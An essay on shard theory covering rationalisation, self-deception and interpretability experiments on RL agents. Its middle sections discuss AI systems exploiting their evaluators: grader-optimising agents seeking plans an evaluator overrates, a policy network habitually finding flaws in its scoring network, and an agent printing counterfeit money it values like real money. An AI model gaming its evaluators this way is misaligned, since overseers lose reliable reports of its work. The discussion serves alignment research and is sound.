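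For the man to have one utility function, these weights must also stay the same everywhere. If the alcohol-shard's weight rises whenever he enters a bar, he maximises one function at home and another at the bar. The result also assumes that every shard assigns a value to every plan, which many simple shards don't. Udell allows for this by suggesting that negotiating shards might look for a common policy that satisfies each shard in the contexts where that shard applies. He adds that nothing determines what the policy recommends outside those contexts. He compares this to moral philosophy, where people look for a rule that fits all their intuitions about particular cases.

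Even if the shards did settle on one goal, they might instead have reached a different one. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them but panics when a spider is nearby. If this person grows up where spiders are rare, they may conclude that they like spiders, and later treat their fear as an exception or try to suppress it. If they had met spiders as often as they read about them, they might have concluded that spiders are interesting but frightening. The same three reactions can produce different values, depending on which ones the person notices and combines first.

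Ruthenis also describes how a person might resolve a direct conflict, such as smoking versus health. If the desire to smoke is always weaker, it loses. But the person may realise that they smoke to relax and to feel cool, and find something else that does both, such as a stylish fidget toy. This kind of solution requires no compromise on what smoking provided. Once the person acts on the new value, the rewards that used to strengthen the old shards may strengthen it instead, and the old shards then fade.

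One shard may also win by depriving the others of rewards. The fifth of the nine theses in Chan's appraisal is that agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will gain control. A strategic health-shard keeps the person out of sweet shops, so the sweet-shard receives no rewards while the health-shard continues to grow. Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard has a single logit. If two shards start with equal logits, and the first gains one point from each of five rewards while the second gains nothing, the chance that the agent follows the second falls from 50% to about 0.7%.

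Chan wasn't sure it would happen this way. He expected agents to become more coherent over time, but thought shards might merge and reconcile instead of seizing power. One commenter asked why a real agent wouldn't then make shards obsolete. Another answered that the shards acting together are the agent, so a more coherent agent would still be made of shards.

The toy model also leaves out context. If the health-shard is rewarded while the person is planning routes, the rewards may strengthen it in that context but much less in front of a shelf of sweets. Avoiding sweets also prevents updates to the sweet-shard, even if acting on it would no longer lead to reward. The sweet-shard might therefore be as strong after a year of avoidance as it was before, as Udell's binge drinker finds with alcohol when he comes across a drink.

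Ruthenis argues that inconsistent values harm an agent, because an agent that keeps changing its mind works against itself and others can exploit it. Shops exploit such inconsistency to some extent by putting sweets beside the till, where shoppers who avoided the sweets aisle will still see them. But a few unwanted sweets do little harm, and many values rarely conflict. Ruthenis's example is a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma, which nothing forces them to combine. So people, at least, seem most likely to keep many separate values, though some will merge and a few strategic ones will gain more control over the person's life.

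## Whether one value can get its way by rationalisation

A shard can win by keeping a person away from whatever would activate its rivals. It can also win if the person thinks of its preferred plan in terms that don't lead those rivals to bid against it. Turner gives the example of a luxury-goods-shard that proposes buying a golden laptop and emphasises that the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. The altruism-shard responds to the predicted help, which makes the person more likely to buy the laptop. Turner thinks this is what people commonly call motivated reasoning.

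This is rationalisation, which means producing reasons that make a plan acceptable when something else drives it. It also looks like deception, which is puzzling if shards have no private beliefs. The luxury-shard can't hide information from the altruism-shard, and the altruism-shard has no beliefs of its own that could be false. But a shard responds only to the inputs that reach it, so a thought can mislead it by changing those inputs. We can say that a thought misleads a shard when it leads the shard to bid differently than it would have with a full and accurate forecast of the plan.

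### How to mislead a shard that has no beliefs

A rationalisation could help one value prevail in three ways. It could distort the forecast that all the shards use, describe the plan in terms that don't trigger an opposing shard, or keep the person from asking a question that would have raised an objection.

The woman with the free afternoon is choosing between eating cake alone, going for a run and meeting a friend at a café. Suppose she tells herself that she will run twice as far tomorrow, although she never does. Her world model now predicts a cake followed by a long run, so her health-shard bids less strongly against the cake. The forecast is wrong for every shard that uses it, including the sweet-shard that benefits from the mistake. Her wants have influenced her expectations, as in Pope's example of the beetles.

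She might instead think of the cake as "a reward after a hard week". This needn't change any of her predictions. If someone asked how she would feel after eating the cake, she could still answer correctly at once. But her health-shard grew out of occasions that involved sugar, exercise and feeling sluggish, and the new description brings none of these to mind.

Or she might never think about what comes afterwards. Her world model could predict that the cake will spoil her appetite for dinner, but only if something prompts her to think about dinner.

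A reader's comment on *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, the essay that contains Turner's planning loop, describes how a question can go unasked without any deception. Someone who fears spiders decides to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. They never imagine the night in any detail, so their spider-shard doesn't oppose the plan until they wake up with a spider on their nose. Another commenter disputes much of this reader's account of planning but accepts that a person who never considers whether a plan involves spiders will decide without regard to them. This becomes rationalisation only if something, such as wanting to win the bet, steers the person away from the question.

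Asking the woman what will happen if she eats the cake would help tell the routes apart. If her forecast is distorted, she will confidently give a wrong answer. If she has merely described the cake favourably, she will answer correctly at once. If she never considered the consequences, she will need a moment to work them out, and the answer may surprise her. The question can change her decision, so it would have to come after she had decided.

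### The cake as a reward

The favourable description is the easiest of these routes to put into numbers. In the earlier table, the sweet-shard's 6 and the health-shard's −4 gave eating cake alone a sum of 2, well behind the café. Suppose that the health-shard bids only −0.5 against "a reward after a hard week". The sum for the cake is then

6 − 0.5 + 0 = 5.5,

which beats the café's 5. Under the logit rule, the chance that she eats the cake alone rises from 3.5% to about 55%, and the chance that she goes to the café falls from 71% to 33%. No forecast has changed, and neither has any shard's activation by the sight of cake. The description didn't even have to silence the health-shard completely, since any bid weaker than −1 would have put the cake ahead.

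The excuse works only because she applies it to one plan. An hour at a café with a friend is also a reward after a hard week. If that description weakened the health-shard's objection to the café in the same proportion, from −2 to −0.25, the café's sum would be 6.75 and she would meet her friend. People can therefore check an excuse by asking whether it would support the alternatives equally well.

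A distorted forecast could weaken the health-shard's bid against the cake as much as a favourable description of the cake would, so her choice this afternoon wouldn't show which had happened. But the false forecast would also affect her other plans, which the description would not. If she expects to run twice as far tomorrow, a run today matters less, and her health-shard might bid 3 for it instead of 5. She might also turn down an invitation for tomorrow morning.

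### Excuses without a schemer

The sweet-shard can get its way without understanding the health-shard or intending to mislead it. Suppose the woman sometimes thinks "cake" and sometimes "a reward after a hard week". With the numbers above, she eats the cake about 16 times as often after the second thought as after the first. Credit assignment then strengthens whatever she was thinking just before she tasted the sugar. After enough afternoons, the second thought will come to her more readily than the first. She will have learned to make excuses the way the baby learned to turn round for her juice.

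Timing also helps the excuse, because under Udell's thirty-second rule the sugar arrives soon enough to strengthen it, while the sluggishness comes an hour later, when she is thinking about something else. This kind of learning should therefore favour excuses for plans with quick benefits and delayed drawbacks, and people do seem to make most of their excuses for such plans.

*Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion, makes a similar point about intention with a comparison to a role-playing game. The organiser has planned epic battles, but the players discover that, under the rules, mixing bread, garlic and a weak healing potion produces enormous explosions. They kill every enemy and ruin the organiser's plans. They have nothing against the organiser and are just trying hard to win by the rules they were given.

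A contributor to the same discussion explains how a general habit of looking for loopholes could survive even as people learn to see through particular excuses. The contributor imagines an AI with one network that chooses actions and another that evaluates the results. About every 100 training steps, the first network finds a flaw in the second and gets an undeservedly high score, which strengthens the habit of trying odd tricks. Human trainers correct the evaluation over the next 50 steps or so, but the correction changes only the evaluating network and never penalises the habit. The habit then gets no reinforcement for another 50 steps, until the first network finds a new flaw. The contributor thinks this occasional reinforcement might be enough to keep the habit alive.

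The opponent in the exchange replied that circuits which reliably produce good results get reinforced all the time, so the habit of trying tricks should lose influence relative to them. This seems right if both compete for the same decisions. But in a person, an excuse for cake competes mostly with other thoughts about cake, and among those it may be the one that most reliably leads to sugar. The woman may stop accepting "a hard week" as an excuse once she notices that every week is hard, but by then she may be using birthdays instead.

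### Value-child and evaluation-child

Turner nevertheless argues that minds made of shards have a reason not to fool themselves. He imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school, and supposes she could choose what he cares about. She could make him a "value-child", who cares about working hard, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard.

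The two boys might behave alike while they are young. As the evaluation-child gets cleverer, he has more reason to look for plans that his mother would overrate. If she finds the gym teacher attractive and so overrates any plan that involves the teacher, the evaluation-child will want to exploit that. The value-child has no reason to exploit her mistakes, because fooling her wouldn't mean that he had worked hard.

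Turner calls an agent like the evaluation-child a grader-optimiser, because it seeks plans that an evaluator scores highly rather than seeking the outcome the evaluator was meant to measure. The evaluator could be part of the agent's own mind. A commenter compared grader-optimisation to trying to convince yourself that you have made a million dollars instead of trying to make it.

The optimiser's curse, the tendency of top-scoring options to be overrated, badly affects grader-optimisers. If *n* plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the top score will be too high by about 0.85*σ* on average when *n* is 3, and by about 3.2*σ* when *n* is 1,000. In Turner's own example, he is choosing between three research directions and happens to feel grumpy while considering one of them. He may reject it unfairly, but he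 doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. The normal distribution probably understates the risk of the larger search, since a search through a vast range of plans could find one designed to fool the evaluator completely.

In Turner's account, a value doesn't face such a search because it helps direct the search. Shards bid on what to think about next, just as they bid on other plans. Suppose an AI that wants diamonds could either improve its method of making them or spend time imagining a superintelligence trying to trick it. Its world model predicts that imagining the superintelligence would lead to a worthless plan and few diamonds, so its diamond-shard bids against starting. This is what Turner means when he says that values steer optimisation and are not optimised against.

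He also describes the value-child's first morning at school. The boy's friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that if he stays, his game-shard will become active and he will daydream through Mr Buck's maths class and learn less, so his new shard for hard work bids for leaving. He feels himself looking for an excuse, asks a boy called Steven about problem 3 of the homework, and walks off. So even in Turner's example, the boy gives a reason that isn't his real motive, but he gives it to his friends, and it serves the value he was trying to protect.

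The value-child can still make mistakes. A commenter called tailcalled suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and die when a friend operated on him. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that the boy isn't looking for plans that fool him.

### Whether values are safer than evaluations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that instilling a value can go wrong too. The mother might accidentally produce an "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, a trainer who mistook pictures of diamonds for real diamonds might reward an AI for plans that produced the pictures, and so build a shard that favours pictures. Such an AI would make more pictures because it valued them, not because it was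 fooling itself.

Turner answered that a value doesn't have to be perfect to work. A person who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still value candy. Shah accepted that losing one small component does little harm, but worried about shards that push for the wrong thing, since Turner himself says that shards do the optimising. For people, then, Turner's argument protects whatever values they already have. Someone whose health-shard responds to weight but not to sleep can ruin their health without fooling it.

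Steven Byrnes made the related point that a plan may look like an exploit to an AI's programmer but like a clever, unconventional idea to the AI. The same could be true within a person. Calling cake "a reward after a hard week" is an excuse by the health-shard's standards, but it may also be a fair description.

Vivek Hebbar suggested a standard that would settle such questions. In his framework, an agent is loyal to an idealised utility function, and its actual evaluations are fallible estimates of that function. The agent can then predict that a wide search for its top-rated plan would find one it had overrated, and so decide not to search that way. Turner doubted that people have any such function behind their shards. If he is right, we can judge a shard's mistakes only against what that shard, or the person's other shards, would favour with better information.

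Shah also doubted that Turner had drawn a clear line between the two kinds of agent. The planning loop Turner sketched keeps revising its plan to get a higher output from the diamond-shard, so Shah asked why it wasn't a grader-optimiser. Turner answered that the diamond-shard responds to how many diamonds a plan will produce, whereas a grader-optimiser responds to the grade the plan will get. Shah replied that both choose according to the output of some fallible model. Turner conceded that he had no satisfying definition, but he thought the two agents would also have learned to make different plans. An agent rewarded for diamonds would have learned about diamonds, while one rewarded for high grades would have learned tricks for getting them, such as studying how the grader works.

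This is a good reply for a mind with one shard, but the same reasoning is less reassuring when there are several. The woman's sweet-shard has been rewarded when she ate cake, and she often ate cake only because some thought had stopped her health-shard from opposing it. Her history has therefore trained her to produce such thoughts. Turner accepts that one shard can feed another misleading inputs, as the luxury-shard does. He expects this to stop once an agent is clever enough for its values to reach an agreement, but people evidently haven't reached that point.

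### The counterfeit-money exchange

In the LessWrong discussion, the contributor who described the loophole habit thought the danger came from planning itself, because a planner looks for whatever gets a high value and so will tend to find anything the value function overrates. The opponent replied that the rest of the agent uses the planner as a tool, and that people usually ask themselves how to get to the bar or win a promotion, rather than which plan would impress them most.

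The two argued first about "Liemonds", imaginary objects that an AI's value function mistakes for diamonds and that are much easier to make. They then discussed an agent whose training has left it with a value function that rates counterfeit money at least as highly as real money. The contributor said that such an agent would happily print its own without deceiving itself, and that only the people who had wanted real dollars would have reason to complain.

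The opponent found this combination strange. The agent's world model would have to contain enough information about counterfeiting to plan it, while its value function didn't distinguish fake money from real. The opponent asked why the value function would ignore the fact that the money is fake if that fact is part of the predicted state it receives. The contributor answered that a value function doesn't need to know or think about anything, because it only turns a predicted state into a number. The agent didn't need any experience of counterfeiting either. Nikola Tesla had no three-phase motor in his world model before he invented one, but he knew enough about electricity to work out how it would behave.

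Both were partly right, because a value function can receive a fact without responding to it, as the doughnut-shard can with the prediction of regret. If the money-shard receives the fact that the money is fake and doesn't respond, the agent that prints it is acting on a badly aimed value. But if the shard would have bid against a plan that included the word "fake", and the agent thought of the job as "opening a printing shop", the description misled the shard.

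The opponent's stronger argument was that training shapes which plans an agent comes up with. The agent earned money during training by doing tasks, so it learned to think of tasks. Something similar happens with a program that generates pictures of faces. If it produces 10,000 pictures and a second, easily fooled program picks the five that look most like faces, the opponent would bet that all five are faces, because the generator rarely produces anything else. The contributor agreed with the prediction but said it held only for limited searches. Choosing the best of 10,000 pictures amounts to about 13 bits of selection, since log<sub>2</sub> 10,000 ≈ 13.3. If finding a picture that fools the second program takes 20 bits, this search is probably safe, but one that examined several million pictures might not be.

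The plans that occur to people aren't a neutral sample, so considering only a handful for an afternoon, as most people do, may be less safe than it seems. If past rewards have made "a reward after a hard week" one of the first thoughts to occur to the woman, her health-shard can misjudge a plan even if she does no searching.

### When the shard under attack is inactive

Turner says that reflective agents avoid misleading inputs to their "currently activated values". He grants that a diamond-shard can receive a misleading input, and claims only that the shard won't bid for a plan in which it fools itself. Neither statement covers a shard that is inactive while the person is deciding what to think about.

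Suppose that before the woman considers the cake, she can either look for reasons to treat herself or think about something else. Her sweet-shard bids 2 for looking. If her health-shard is active and predicts where this will lead, it bids −3. The total is then −1, and under the logit rule she starts looking with a probability of about 27%. If nothing has activated the health-shard, the total is 2 and the probability is about 88%. If she does look, then by the time she thinks of the cake she already has a description of it that draws only a weak objection. So Turner's argument applies only when the health-shard is already active.

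The same limit applies to the man with the holiday home, since Turner assumes that the man starts outside it. Once he is inside, the shards that would object to his excuses for losing his temper may have little influence.

A commenter on Turner's essay imagined the value-child on a tropical island. A pandemic has closed his school, and he is staying with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. He can put off his recorded lessons indefinitely, and nothing around him activates the shards that made him work at school. The commenter thought the child could still work if he had consciously adopted "working hard" as a goal, because he could then check each plan for distractions. Likewise, someone who had made "no spiders" an explicit rule could check for spiders before agreeing to sleep in a haunted house.

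The reply was that some shard must still bid for keeping the goal in mind and for acting on what the check reveals. Without one, the person would notice that the plan involved spiders and carry on regardless. So an explicit goal doesn't remove the need for an active shard, but it changes which one has to be active. A general concern with keeping one's resolutions could be enough, and almost any temptation might activate it, whereas the health-shard responds mainly to food and exercise.

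People seem to have defences of this general kind. A commenter in *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* imagines a genie handing us a 30,000-word book perfectly designed to convince us that it contains the solution to a problem. Most readers would distrust the book before opening it, whatever the problem was. Another contributor observes that people who know they are fallible try to avoid situations that could make them act against their better judgement. But it is harder to distrust one's own rationalisation, such as a pleasant thought about one's hard week, than a book from a genie.

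Looking for an excuse can also activate the shard that the excuse is meant to overrule. Someone thinking of reasons to eat cake may think of sugar, which would activate the health-shard before they finish. Excuses should therefore work best when they come quickly, or when they don't involve anything the opposing shard responds to.

### Choosing not to know

The best evidence that people leave some questions unasked comes from experiments on whether they choose to find out how their actions affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked people to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In the basic version, option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave each of them $5. Of 19 choosers, 14 (74%) took the fair option, B.

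In another version, A still gave the chooser $6 and B gave $5, but a coin toss had decided what the stranger would get. The stranger's amounts were either the same as before or reversed, so that A gave the stranger $5 and B gave $1. The chooser could click a button to find out which, for free. Of 32 choosers, 14 (44%) didn't click. In the 16 cases where the amounts were the same as in the basic version, only 6 choosers (38%) picked B.

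If the chooser hasn't clicked, the stranger's expected payment is $3 under either option. A shard that values the stranger's payment then has no basis for preferring one, while a shard that values the chooser's own payment favours A. The forecast is accurate given what the chooser knows, and the options are described neutrally, so the second shard's advantage comes entirely from the missing answer. A fairness-shard that reliably protected its own inputs would have bid for clicking. Many of these people seem to have had one that was strong enough to choose B when they knew the facts, but too weak, or too inactive, to make them look.

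Some of them may not have bothered to find out. Zachary Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014) varied the default. When people had to click to learn the stranger's payment, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either to learn it or to decline, 25% declined. When it appeared unless they clicked to avoid it, only 3% did. Inaction explains much of the original result, but not the quarter who declined when asked directly. The pattern fits shard theory quite well, because having to refuse the information brings the stranger to mind and so may activate the fairness-shard.

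In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu, Ivan Soraperra and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. People who chose to find out were about 7 points more generous than people who were told, which suggests that those who look are partly a more altruistic group to begin with. Vu and colleagues conclude that many of the others want an excuse to keep thinking well of themselves, which would make their avoidance rationalisation rather than oversight.

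There is less direct evidence for favourable descriptions, but *License to Sin* (2012), by Jessie de Witt Huberts and colleagues, comes close to the cake example. They led some participants to believe that they had put more effort into a task than others had, although everyone had done the same work. These participants then ate more snacks, with no sign that their self-control had weakened. Feeling that they have earned a treat probably doesn't change how people expect a snack to affect their health. But the experiment didn't measure those expectations, so some participants may have believed that their effort would make up for the calories.

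### Reasons that people find afterwards

Rationalisation often comes after the act. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that this is useful because habits, instincts and social norms, which influence people without any calculation of what would be best, often contain useful information. A person can make some of that information available for later reasoning by working out which beliefs and desires would have made an action rational, and then adopting them. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. It is a fiction because the person did not act for those reasons.

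Suppose the woman has eaten cake on most Fridays out of habit, and concludes that she must find it restful. Ruthenis's camper makes a similar inference when he works out that crunching in the forest is a warning. If she is right, her world model has improved, but if she is wrong, every shard that uses the model now has a distorted forecast, and the next cake will be easier to justify.

An experiment shows how such a belief can form. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, then paid some $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students who received $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, compared with −0.05 for those who received $20 and −0.45 for those who hadn't been asked to say anything. The $1 gave students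 little reason to call the tasks enjoyable, and they apparently came to believe some of what they had said.

Cushman's critics doubt that such changes serve to pass on information. Jake Quilty-Dunn's reply, *Rationalization Is Irrational and Self-Serving, but Useful* (2020), argues that the changes protect people's view of themselves as competent, moral and consistent, which is useful mainly because it keeps them motivated. The peg-turning result seems to favour Quilty-Dunn, since the tasks were dull and the students ended up further from the truth. But one experiment designed to produce a false belief doesn't show how often rationalisation produces false beliefs in everyday life, so Cushman could be right about most rationalisations even if he is wrong about the ones that interest psychologists.

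Either way, this evidence supports a distorted forecast more than a favourable description, because people came to believe something new. It also suggests that the distortion can build up. The excuse someone makes after eating one cake becomes part of the forecast for the next, which benefits the sweet-shard even though it did not produce the excuse.

### Self-deception with and without a divided mind

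Philosophers have long disagreed about whether self-deception requires a divided mind. If one person deceives another, the deceiver knows the truth and the victim doesn't. Someone who deceived themselves in the same way would seemingly have to both know the truth and not know it.

In *Deception and Division* (1985), Donald Davidson explains self-deception by dividing the mind. His example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and been discouraged by his instructor. Carlos knows that the evidence as a whole points to another failure. The thought is painful, so he has a motive to believe that he will pass, and he dwells on his charm and on knowing the examiner. Davidson argues that Carlos's belief that he will probably fail helps cause his belief that he will pass, and that he can hold both only because a division in his mind keeps them apart. Carlos also has to set aside his usual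 rule of believing what all the evidence supports.

Davidson's divisions give little support to the idea that each shard has its own private beliefs, even though the two look similar. He doesn't treat the parts of the mind as independent agents, and he separates beliefs that conflict with each other, much as in Lewis's example of his fragmented beliefs about Princeton. Carlos's desire to drive and his desire to avoid embarrassment could both rely on the same hopeful forecast.

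Alfred Mele's *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) explains self-deception without dividing the mind. Mele argues that people deceive themselves when a desire biases how they treat the evidence, and they come to believe something false even though the evidence they have counts against it. They don't have to believe the truth first, or intend to deceive anyone. One of his examples is Don, who hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his article. Don decides that the referees misunderstood him, but when he rereads their comments a few weeks later in a calmer mood, he sees that they were right.

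Don's desire has distorted the shared forecast. Mele also describes people who attend selectively to the evidence they have, which is how a favourable description works, and people who gather evidence selectively, which is how a question goes unasked. A desire can bias each of these steps without any part of the person hiding the truth from the rest, so Mele's account fits very well with shards that share a world model.

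Skilful avoidance is harder for Mele to explain. Suppose a man is in debt and never opens his bank statements. He may have learned to leave the envelopes alone because past statements upset him. That requires no belief about what is in them. But suppose he also turns off his phone on the day the bank usually calls, and changes the subject when a friend mentions a budgeting app. He has never been in these situations before, so he can't have learned each response separately. Something in his mind must predict that the call and the conversation would lead to bad news.

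A shared world model can make that prediction. It may contain a vague suspicion that looking would be unpleasant, and the shards that respond to predicted distress can bid against looking before the man works out what he owes. Davidson's explanation would be more plausible if the man knew the exact amount. For example, he might sincerely estimate that he owed £500 and plan his holiday on that basis, yet always stop spending when his true debt reached £4,800, just short of his £5,000 limit. A vague suspicion couldn't guide him so precisely, so some part of his mind would have to be using a figure that he couldn't use when planning the holiday.

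## What experiments on trained networks show

Researchers can look inside an artificial neural network in ways they can't look inside a person's mind. They can record its activations, the numbers its units produce while it runs, then change some of them and see how the network's behavior changes. So far they have found several goals in one network and plans in another, but they have not shown several goals bidding over plans in the same network.

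### Cheese or the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind that Turner supervised, examined a network that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network received a picture of the maze and chose a move at each step. Reaching the cheese brought a reward and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for that corner earned almost as much reward as heading for the cheese.

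Once the cheese can be anywhere, the two habits lead to different places. The trained agent went to the cheese in some mazes, and in others it ignored the cheese and went towards the top right. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

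The agent's choice between cheese and corner depended on straight-line distance, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall seems to have attracted the agent even though the walk was long. This slightly favours shard theory over the view that the agent had one fixed ranking of outcomes. An agent with a fixed ranking and a dislike of long walks could also switch between cheese and corner as the distances changed, but it would care about the number of steps. The evidence isn't decisive, because the network might have used straight-line distance as a rough guide to the length of the walk.

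About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese, and replaced their activations with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, though they also affect the agent in some other way.

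Mini and colleagues set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, at a single point in one of the cheese channels. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked better for places closer to the agent's usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that nobody has found.

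Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there. Making both changes at once produced both effects, as one would expect if two influences contribute separately to the choice. But adding the cheese vector did not strengthen the pursuit of cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not weaken the pursuit of the corner.

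It is also unclear whether these edits changed what the agent values or what it represents as true. A person might walk past the doughnut table because they think the doughnuts are gone or because they no longer like doughnuts. Mini and colleagues seem mostly to have changed what the network represents as true, since subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. This is good evidence that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to act, but weaker evidence for a cheese-shard that responds to that representation.

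In a forum exchange about the study, a commenter predicted that a stronger agent, trained together with an explicit model of its environment, would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time under the same conditions. One of the study's authors said this would be somewhat surprising but would not matter much for shard theory as an account of language models. The author added that networks trained with the cheese spread over a 15-by-15 area still sometimes went to the corner. So the pull towards the corner does not depend on a very narrow training area.

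### A toy agent with many rewards

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a June 2025 post, describes an agent with many sources of reward, whereas the maze network had only one. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and killing monsters. It was a network with about 5 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it trained for a billion steps.

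The researcher first looked for goals in the agent's activations, using simple classifiers called linear probes to predict what the agent would gather, make or interact with next. The probes were accurate, but so were classifiers that received only the state of the game. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The failure to steer the agent is better evidence for this than the comparison of classifiers, which is weak because the state of the game may make the next action obvious. In that case, the probes would predict no better than the other classifiers even if the agent did represent goals.

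The researcher retrained copies of the agent, each with a single reward, such as one for killing cows, and found which weights had changed most. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of these weights into the original agent was enough to make it do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons involved many of the same weights, presumably because they require similar skills.

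The post compares these results to the strengthening of shards, which respond immediately when their conditions apply and do no long-term planning. The comparison is reasonable, and the overlap between tasks fits Turner's expectation that shards reuse one another's circuits. But retraining can also build a new influence rather than strengthen an old one. One of the copies was rewarded for placing stone on lava, which in ordinary play was useful only for getting around. The transplant shows that a few weights are enough to change what the agent pursues, but not that those weights contained a goal before retraining.

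### One learner or four

Unlike the previous two studies, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent does better when it learns to meet each of its needs separately rather than all together. The simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different corner. It had a level for each resource, like hunger or thirst, which fell a little at every step and rose when the agent stood where that resource was. The aim was to keep all four levels at 5. An agent that stayed in the best place for one resource would run short of the others.

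One version of the agent had a single network that learned from a single reward. The other had four smaller networks, one for each resource, with about the same total number of weights. Each of the four estimated how much reward every move would bring for its own resource. The agent added the four estimates for each move and usually took the move with the highest total.

The four networks did not share a world model. They received the same view of the grid and the same four levels, but each learned its own features from them. Each network predicted only reward, not what the agent would see next. The agent therefore resembles a mind whose shards evaluate separately and add up their bids, without a shared forecast of what a plan would lead to.

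The set of four networks learned faster. Learning agents usually start by acting at random to discover what works. The single network needed a carefully chosen period of random action, but the four networks did as well as the best single networks with hardly any. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network explored while the others were in control. For example, if the food network sends the agent to one corner, the water network learns what is there.

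The set of four also coped better with a sudden change. Halfway through, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the levels at 20, far above its target. The four-network agent kept the other three levels steady, and the single-network agent did not clearly recover. But the way they calculated the reward may explain much of this. The single network's reward was the fall in

*D* = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>4</sup>),

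where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the distance of level *i* from its target. If three levels are on target and the fourth is 1 away, correcting it brings a reward of 1. If another level is stuck 15 away from its target, the same correction lowers *D* only from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002. The stuck level made every other reward about 450 times smaller in this case. The separate networks avoided the problem because each had its own reward. The result is a warning about squeezing several needs into one number, and it gives no reason to think that separate beliefs would help.

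The way the four networks learned should also have exposed them to the problem that Laroche and colleagues described, in which every part expects to get its way next and the agent keeps waiting. The agent may have avoided this problem because it gave later rewards little weight. Dulberg and colleagues halved a reward's value for each step of delay, a setting they chose because it suited the single network. The baby kept waiting because, with a discount factor of 0.9, waiting was worth 4.5 and the juice only 3. With a factor of 0.5, waiting would be worth 2.5 and she would go for the juice. An agent that planned further ahead might have needed its parts to share one forecast of its behaviour.

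*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extends the comparison to various environments and larger numbers of needs. Agents with a separate part for each need again did better, and their advantage held up as needs were added. The paper attributes this partly to efficient representation, since a part that serves one need can ignore whatever doesn't affect it. This counts a little against the argument that sharing saves effort. But Pope's main reason for expecting one world model was that the brain learns mostly by prediction, and these simulated agents learned only from reward. An agent with one predictive network feeding four separate evaluations would be a fairer test of shard theory and would show whether the benefit comes from separate rewards or separate networks.

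### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In shard theory, shards bid for and against plans, so it matters whether a network trained only by reward makes plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a puzzle impossible to finish. The network had no built-in model of the game.

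Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the activations for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route, then replaced it when the route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved.

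The researchers also rewrote the plans in puzzles that had a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. When they edited the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials. In puzzles where the choice was about pushing a box, it took the longer route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The plans therefore cause the agent's behaviour.

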